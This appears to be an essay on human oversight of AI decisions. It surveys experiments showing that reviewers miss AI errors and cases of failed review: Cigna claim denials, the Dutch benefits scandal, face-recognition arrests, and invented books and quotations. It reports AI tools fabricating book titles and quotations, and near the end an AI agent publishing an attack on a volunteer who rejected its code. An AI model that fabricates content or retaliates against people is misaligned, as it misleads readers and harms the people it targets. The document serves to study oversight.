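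People also want someone who can answer for the decision. A patient can ask her doctor why he changed her dose and complain if the reason is poor. Lastly, human involvement may make a decision legitimate. Public bodies get part of their authority from the expertise and discretion of their staff, and a court's sentence has force because a judge imposed it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish human involvement that is part of a decision from involvement that corrects one. A judge's involvement in sentencing can be valuable as part of the decision even if it corrects little.

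The argument that human review protects people's dignity is strongest for people about whom a decision is being made. Readers of an AI-written newspaper article are owed accuracy, but nobody is judging them, so an editor's approval adds little to their dignity.

An official who approves a file without reading it has not responded to the person's circumstances. The argument about answerability has a similar limit. Sterz and colleagues hold that a reviewer is morally responsible only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which are three of the four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer who could not have known about an error, or could not have changed it, is therefore not properly answerable for it. The defence supports a real hearing, even if it catches few errors, but not a nominal check.

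### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress human discretion and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that the policies had little basis in evidence about what reviewers can do. He also argues that they cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it should have fixed or rejected.

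Green's best example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores but allowed judges to use them as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

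Much of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and other predictive tools that predate today's language models, and he accepts that research could improve review. Later experiments measure in more detail how often people correct AI errors. But his second objection would apply even if reviewers were perfect. If critics oppose police face recognition because it expands surveillance, checking every match more carefully does not address their concern and may make the system harder to challenge.

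In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the phrase "human in the loop", which they say can reassure people without telling them what the human does. They suggest asking what the human can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

A reviewer can also protect the organisation from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

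One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and the operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the pumps that would have helped. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

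In another case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Public attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. When Elish wrote, it was the driver who faced possible criminal charges.

Operators do not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had identified the fault after months of work, before the story came out, and partly because the technicians could not have seen it. A few well-known accidents can't show how common misplaced blame is, and people who run machines differ from people who check text.

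Still, the cases weaken the argument that review makes someone answerable for a decision, since the person who answers for it may not have controlled it. Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man because of a wrong face match. The police chief blamed the investigators and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Disciplining a detective does little to protect the next person the software misidentifies.

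### Oversight beyond the individual reviewer

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which moves the main decision earlier and puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. He does not want to abolish human review.

In the first stage, the agency justifies the algorithm in writing. It has to show that using the algorithm does not cross a "red line", such as violating basic rights, and then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In cases between these two, people should keep deciding alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

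If the plan relies on human review, the agency also has to show that the review works. Green recommends testing it in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will do the job, and monitoring it after launch. In the arithmetic example, the agency would have to estimate Eva's and Frank's rates before trusting them with real files.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the plan. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Councillors could still approve a bad system, but they would find it harder to blame a junior official for it afterwards.

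The proposal is for governments, so it would not cover a private hospital's inbox tool, though a hospital could run the same tests. It would also have to account for software changes, because approval based on one model is little evidence of how well people can check its replacement.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that expertise comes from working with others, and that the quality of oversight therefore depends on how the professionals who use AI relate to one another, to the developers, and to the people affected.

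AI can reduce doctors' contact with colleagues. A doctor who has a confidently worded AI draft may not ask a colleague about a doubtful dose. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. Contact with developers also matters, because doctors can report recurring errors and help correct the data, and developers can change a system that no reviewer alone could make safe.

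The reviewer's relationship with the people affected could help even when the reviewer has missed an error. If the woman with the tablet can easily reach her doctor, she might ask whether the new dose is safe with her kidney trouble before she cuts the tablet in two. Her question would raise a fact that the draft left out and the doctor overlooked.

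## Experiments on whether reviewers correct AI errors

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch AI errors by giving them outputs with known errors and counting the corrections. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients. They asked 20 primary care doctors to edit and send 18 drafts in a simulated inbox, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

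*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool, and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each draft without correcting its error. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, studies of drafted replies commonly track how much of the text clinicians change and how long the messages are. A hospital that used these measures to judge review would rate a doctor as diligent for rewriting the greeting, even if the draft still had the wrong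 dose.

Doctors could do worse or better in practice than they did in the simulation. Errors are probably rarer in a real inbox than four in 18 drafts, and Biro and colleagues suspect that doctors become less alert when most drafts are sound. But doctors may also take more care with real patients and know things about them that a draft leaves out.

### False alarms and missing information

Few experiments report both how often reviewers catch AI errors and how often they override correct outputs, but *EduPanel* (2026) does. Experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. If they had changed every assessment they disagreed with, and made the correct ones wrong by doing so, their review would have reduced the number of errors only if the AI was wrong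 more than about 18.5% of the time.

The experts caught 51% of the errors in which the AI had reported something that was not there, but only 40% of those in which it had missed something. The doctors in the simulated inbox had a similar difficulty. Only five of the 20 flagged the reply about the child with ketoacidosis, perhaps because general advice about stomach viruses can be sensible in itself. *For the record* (O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI tools that write clinical notes, explains that a reviewer can find an omission only by recognising what is absent. In the studies it covers, omissions were also more common than invented statements.

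### Noticing that a system has failed

A reviewer who misses individual errors might still notice that a system has started to go wrong and have it switched off. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students.

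Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified each one as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since there were only two possible answers. Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed.

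Half of the participants had to judge each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their judgement. This method, called *cognitive forcing*, is meant to make people treat the AI's answer as a second opinion rather than a starting point. It did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, the cognitive forcing group scored 52%, against 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first.

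The group's first answers help explain why. Their accuracy before they saw the AI's advice did not fall significantly over the experiment, so they could still tell normal heart sounds from abnormal ones. But the AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. Participants also lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves.

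Cognitive forcing might work better where a reviewer can look for more evidence. A doctor who disagrees with an AI about a real patient can check the pulse or order a scan, but these participants could only replay the same recording. The AI's failure was also unusually abrupt. For the last ten recordings, the researchers paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so the AI's bad advice may not be the only cause of the low scores.

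Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A person working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants did not meet the first standard at the start, when they scored 81% and the AI scored 90%. They did not meet the second later, when they did better than the AI but worse than people who had not yet seen its advice. A patient would therefore have been better off with the AI alone at the start and with the doctor alone at the end.

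This is a reason not to rely on individual doctors to spot a malfunction. A hospital that tracks results across thousands of patients could notice a sudden drop in the share of hearts rated abnormal, which no doctor could see from ten recordings.

### Harsh errors and lenient errors

Reviewers may treat errors that hurt a person differently from errors that favour them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. In the harsh version, four were right and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was right and the fair mark was 2.

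The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away from it.

| Error in the suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought an AI had given them. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference.

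Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the harsh error 22% larger, but the raw averages, 1.386 and 1.586, differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers in each group, such as their subject, county and experience. The regression estimates the effect at 0.302 points, which the researchers divided by the raw average of 1.386. Adjusting is a normal way to make an estimate more precise, but the true effect could still be much smaller or larger. The 95% confidence interval in their table runs from about 0.10 to 0.50 points, or roughly 8% to 36%.

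Most of the remaining error was unrelated to AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were still 1.4 points from the fair one on average, although they had the list of right answers. They also corrected harsh marks more fully than lenient ones, which favoured students by about half a point. The AI label reduced that advantage to about a quarter of a point.

Teachers may have taken strictness as a sign that the AI was competent. Their opinions of the grader gave some support for this, but they were asked only after the marking, so they could have been justifying what they had just done. The stakes were also low, since the student was invented and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. It is unclear whether officials would be as slow to correct a harsh AI decision about a benefit claim.

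### Biased recommendations

Discrimination is harder to catch than the errors in the heart and marking experiments, where each case had a right answer, because each discriminatory decision may look reasonable on its own. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discrimination with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if they picked people who had done more sums or repaid more money.

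Some professionals chose without AI advice. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those advised by the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who chose alone favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, while those with the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

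The generic AI had this effect even though the professionals did not follow it closely. They followed both AIs equally, and an applicant with a clearly better grade still had only about a 55% chance of being chosen. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias.

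An AI that influences recruiters only weakly can still do harm if it always favours the same group. Suppose 1,000 women each compete for a job with an equally good man, and the AI's grades raise each man's chance from 50% to 55%. About 50 women lose jobs they would otherwise have got. The recruiters still choose against the AI's grades nearly half the time, so an auditor who looked for excessive agreement with the AI would find nothing suspicious.

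Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement. They recruited 528 people online in the United States, most of whom were not experienced recruiters. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified. The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves to simulate systems with different amounts of racial bias.

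Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants copied the bias almost exactly. In high-status jobs, for example, the simulated AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. When the AI recommended candidates of only one race, participants favoured that race about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status jobs. This happened whether the AI favoured White or non-White candidates.

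The design probably raised these figures. Participants had to choose three of four equally good candidates, so every choice favoured one group, and using the AI's advice to break a tie is not in itself a mistake. The professionals in the Commission's study had more information to distinguish between applicants and could earn money by choosing well.

In some conditions, the AI's recommendations changed the choices even of participants who rated them as poor. Taking a test of unconscious bias before reading the résumés may have helped a little. The University of Washington says that bias dropped by 13% when participants did this, but the individual comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant.

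### Reviewers who improved the result

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, corrected some of an AI's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses data from 58,765 real vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list or skip it, and could then search the database themselves.

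The researchers divided a woman's chance of being selected by a man's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. If the company had simply contacted the AI's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.699. It was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and searched on their own, and 0.854 when they looked at the list before searching.

The comparison between 0.813 and 0.854 is fairly weak evidence that the AI helped. Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two sets of jobs may differ. The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI is stronger because it comes from the same jobs. For jobs where recruiters used the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791.

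Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, whereas the résumés in Wilson and colleagues' experiment made race obvious. This may be one reason the recruiters did better, though they also had professional experience and could look beyond the AI's list. The ratio is also a limited measure of fairness, because it does not show whether recruiters contacted the best-qualified people and it averages over differences between occupations. In nursing and childcare, for example, men were more likely than women to hear from a recruiter.

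Human review seems to have succeeded even more clearly in medicine. O'Kane and colleagues write that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are the shares of notes with at least one error that could affect a patient's care. They come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that American doctors dictated in 2016.

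Doctors deserve only a small part of the credit. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text first, and this reduced the share of notes with a significant error from 63.6% to 14.7%. The doctors then read and signed the notes, which brought it down to 7.8%. Counting individual errors gives a similar picture:

| Version of the notes | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
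|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor | 21 | 7.8% |

The doctors removed about half of the errors that reached them, which is still useful. But a hospital that replaced its transcriptionists with AI and relied only on the doctor's sign-off could not expect the same result.

Transcriptionists and doctors both missed some of the software's omissions. One doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. Missing words made up 34.7% of the errors in the software's text and 40.5% of those in the signed notes.

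AI can also help people review documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where a court can rule against a defendant who does not respond to a claim. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so the court's own check may be the only protection for the rest. The researchers audited 188 cases decided in the creditor's favour and found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% because of defects and reduced the amount in another 10%.

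They then built an assistant that uses language models to check each legal requirement and quotes the relevant passage from the case file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Students gained most on requirements that meant searching long documents, where errors fell by up to 62%. The study measured how well the students and the AI did together, so part of the gain may come from good advice rather than from students catching bad advice.

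### What happened to the people affected

Field data can show whether people use AI outputs at work, but usage rates are weak evidence of whether they correct errors. Mandal and colleagues analysed the records of 75 health workers in New York for *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The staff used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients, and usage rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions to the model.

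NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* suggests that many drafts were irrelevant or did not fit the way staff worked, so low usage does not mean that staff rejected the drafts for being wrong. The tool wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

When staff use fewer drafts, fewer patients receive faulty ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and staff are just as likely to use a faulty draft as a sound one. If they used about a fifth of the drafts, they would use about ten faulty ones. If they missed two-thirds of the errors, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, six or seven patients would receive a message with a serious error. If they used every draft, about 33 patients would. A hospital that makes its drafts more appealing but no more accurate could therefore increase the harm.

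*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that the evidence on human oversight comes largely from controlled studies in which people do artificial checking tasks. Such studies don't directly measure real outcomes for the people affected by AI outputs. The studies described here vary in how close they come to measuring those outcomes.

| Study | Setting | What the researchers measured |
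|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, in Medical Economics | Simulated inbox | Errors in replies that no patient received |
| *EduPanel* | Test with planted errors | Experts' agreement with the AI |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Laboratory, 2023–24 | Classifications of recorded heartbeats |
| Goulas and colleagues | Survey | Marks for an invented student |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Online experiment, 2023 | Selection of real people for small payments |
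| Wilson and colleagues | Online experiment, simulated AI | Selection of invented candidates |
| Kaya and Bogers | Real vacancies, 2023–25 | Which jobseekers recruiters contacted |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real notes, 2016 | Errors in patients' signed records |
| Worledge and colleagues | Simulated review of real cases | Accuracy on legal requirements |
| NYU Tandon | Real inbox, 2023–24 | Use of drafts and time taken |

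Kaya and Bogers come closest to measuring an important outcome for non-users, because a jobseeker whom nobody contacts may never hear of the job. But Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired. The applicants in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment also had something to gain, although being hired paid only about €4.30. None of the medical researchers followed patients to see whether a missed error had harmed them.

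Much of the technology in these experiments is also old. Zhou and colleagues studied speech recognition from 2016, which made obvious mistakes that a current language model would probably avoid. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a newer tool's errors.

### Visible errors, independent evidence and time

Reviewers do best when an error is visible in the text they are reading. Speech recognition produced phrases such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" in place of "serial", and a transcriptionist needs no medical training to see that "cereal" is the wrong word. The reply about the child's stomach bug contained no error that obvious. But reviewers don't always fully correct errors they can see. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them and still kept much of the error.

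Evidence that does not come from the AI also helps reviewers. A transcriptionist can replay the doctor's dictation, a recruiter at Jobindex can search the whole database, and a law student can open the case file. Wilson and colleagues' participants had no such way to decide, because the résumés were equally good. An AI's explanation of its own advice is a poor substitute, but Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations that helped people check the evidence made them less likely to accept wrong recommendations.

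A draft that quoted the woman's latest kidney result beside the new dose would therefore help her doctor more than one that explained at length why the dose was suitable. But a tool that quotes only the evidence it used can still leave out the result that matters. The court assistant reduces this risk by checking a fixed list of requirements, so a missing document shows up as a failure. A similar list for dose changes could include kidney function, other medicines and recent falls. If the kidney result were missing, the doctor would see a blank in the list, which is easier to notice than an omission from a written explanation.

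Checking evidence takes time. At Jobindex, the selection became fairer as recruiters looked more closely. In searches that included the AI's list, the ratio was 0.734 among candidates whose summaries recruiters saw, 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each debt case. In the audit, the files averaged about 55 pages, and research assistants took 14.1 minutes per case.

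Drafted replies leave even less time for checking. The New York staff took a median of 331 seconds to reply when they started from an AI draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch. A doctor who spent an extra half-minute checking each draft against the patient's record would erase the time saved.

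## Where review breaks down in organisations

Researchers decide how long reviewers have and what they can see in an experiment, but at work the employer decides, and it may have reasons to keep reviews short. Six cases from insurance, tax administration, policing, publishing and software show what happens to non-users when reviewers lack something they need. These cases are well known because they went badly, so they can show how review fails but not how often it does.

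### Time: insurance claims at Cigna

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a blood test for vitamin D. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna doctor had signed the denial letter. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

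The denial came from a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness, and software compared claims with the list. The software was simpler than a modern AI model, but its output was reviewed in the same way as an AI's would be. It proposed a denial, and a company doctor had to approve it. Former employees said that the doctors approved denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that approving 50 took only 10 seconds.

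According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the review happens after treatment, nobody loses care. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides of a lawsuit, Cigna also disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" from the claim. Even by Cigna's account, the doctors do not seem to have looked at medical records, which might have explained why a patient needed an unusual test.

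Cigna had a financial reason to keep reviews short. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examined the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small claim was often cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list and estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so a $200 review would have cost more than the denial saved.

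Proper review had protected patients even when no reviewer caught an error, because it cost too much to make refusing small claims worthwhile. Once a reviewer could approve a refusal in about a second, refusing those claims became profitable. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the PXDX cases they had handled, which gave them little reason to slow down.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand without further review. Van Terheyden appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Since that doctor cited the records, a lack of time may not explain the second denial. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor found it justified, and Cigna paid.

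It is unclear how many of the other denials were wrong. According to ProPublica, a congressional committee that questioned Cigna in 2023 noted that about 80% of appealed denials in the company's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. But those were denials of requests to approve treatment in advance, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, but let other parts of the case continue, including a claim that Cigna breached its duty to its members by not having a doctor assess each case. By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a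 timetable under which they would still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### Information: childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. A 2021 Amnesty International investigation found that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

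An official who knows only that a model has flagged an application can't test the reasons for the flag. Suppose the model flags a mother because she is not a Dutch citizen and her income changed in June. If the official could see these reasons, he could dismiss the first as irrelevant and check the second against a payslip. Without them, he has to search the whole file for anything wrong. Childcare applications are complicated, so he may well find an error, such as a missing signature. The error then seems to confirm the model's score, although the score wasn't based on it.

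Citizenship was one of the model's risk indicators. The experiments showed that explanations often don't help reviewers judge a single case. But with a list of reasons, officials would have seen that the model was treating foreign nationals as a greater risk, and someone might then have challenged the model itself.

The tax authority often reclaimed a family's entire benefit over a small error. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some fell into lasting debt or lost their homes. An official who understood the score perfectly would still have had to apply the rule that required full repayment. The model also did not select every family in the scandal, as investigators separately targeted customers of certain childminding agencies. Better information for reviewers would therefore have prevented only part of the harm.

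The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after promising at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. Later that year the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

### Independent evidence: the arrest of Angela Lipps

In July 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Police in West Fargo, a neighbouring city, had used Clearview AI, which searches more than 60 billion images from websites and social media for similar faces. The search pointed to Lipps, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*.

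A Fargo detective then looked at her social media accounts and driving licence photo. The charging document said she appeared to be the suspect because of her facial features, build, hairstyle and hair colour, according to flyingpenguin's *Clear View of Police Using AI to Jail an Innocent Woman*, a blog post that cites police records.

Fargo's police chief said that his department had taken further steps "independent of AI". But comparing photographs is a weak check on software that has already searched for a similar face. Suppose one person in a million looks enough like the thief to convince a detective. In a database of 300 million people, about 300 would look that similar, and at least 299 of them would be innocent. The software is likely to pick one of these 300, so the detective will probably agree with it whether or not it is right. Checking where the person was that day would rule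 out nearly all the innocent people, because where they were doesn't depend on what they look like.

Such evidence was available. Nathan Wessler, a civil liberties lawyer quoted by A&E, says that police had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA and could have checked Lipps's alibi. Nobody from the Fargo police contacted her before the arrest. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that her lawyer later cleared her with bank records showing purchases she made in Tennessee when the fraud took place.

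Lipps spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, where she first appeared in court on 31 October. The detective did not know she was in custody in North Dakota until 5 December, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. The authorities dropped the charges on 23 December but kept the option of charging her again. She left jail the next day.

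The police department first said it had used the right safeguards. Its chief then discovered that the match had come from West Fargo's software and not from a state database, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He apparently learned this only eight months after the arrest. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that he announced new limits on face recognition in March 2026 and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps.

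Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September. Fargo has since asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

A written rule may not be enough to make police look for evidence beyond a face recognition match. Alain Vizcay Osorio says in a lawsuit that the police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy of treating a match only as a lead. Police still arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed in November 2026 and wrote that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided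 whether the detective relied on the match alone.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. This counts only known cases and does not show what share of face matches lead to a wrongful arrest. Lipps could prove where she had been, but someone who had paid in cash and stayed at home that day might have found it much harder.

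### Divided responsibility: invented books and invented quotations

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, although their supposed authors were real. One was *Tidewater Dreams*, a novel attributed to Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list and admitted that he had not checked it. King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers, distributed the supplement, which also appeared in the Philadelphia Inquirer.

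Anyone who searched for the titles could have found the mistake in minutes. King Features had a policy against AI-written content and may have trusted its writer to follow it. The Sun-Times had bought a finished product and later said its newsroom had neither created nor approved it. But readers saw the newspaper's name on the front and could reasonably assume its editors had read the contents.

Adding reviewers can let more errors through if each relies on the others. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone would catch 60% of errors and miss 40%. Three equally careful reviewers, working independently, would together miss only about 6%. But if each assumes that the other two are checking properly, and so catches only 20%, together they would miss about 51%, which is more than one reviewer would miss if she knew that she was solely responsible.

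King Features stopped working with the writer. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition and promised to review its policies on content from outside suppliers.

Far fewer people handled the invented material that the technology site Ars Technica published in February 2026. Its article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer whom an AI agent had attacked online, quoted sentences he had never written. Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the reporter, Benj Edwards, was working from bed with a fever. He had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and by his account he ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words.

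Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says he suspects that the AI could not read the page and so invented plausible but false quotations. Any colleague could have opened the blog and checked them, but apparently nobody did. Edwards said that the journalist who shared the byline had no part in the error.

Ars Technica retracted the article within two days. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. Shambaugh saw the response as a sign that accountability still worked, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect. After the supplement, by contrast, a reader with a complaint had to work out what a freelancer, a syndicator and a newspaper had each failed to do.

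However, making someone responsible for errors does not give a newsroom a second check. Ars Technica's *AI policy* (2026), published in April, makes staff who use AI tools responsible for the accuracy of the result and bars them from passing that responsibility to colleagues or editors. This should make reporters more careful, and it removes the excuse that someone else was checking. But a reporter with a fever may miss his own mistake, however responsible he feels. A rule that another person must open the source of every quotation would protect readers and the person quoted even when the reporter is too ill to check his work properly.

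### Loyalty: AI agents that contact outsiders

The attack on Shambaugh began with a small proposed change to matplotlib, free software that programmers use to draw charts. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who decide which changes to accept. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code meant to make the software slightly faster. He rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn.

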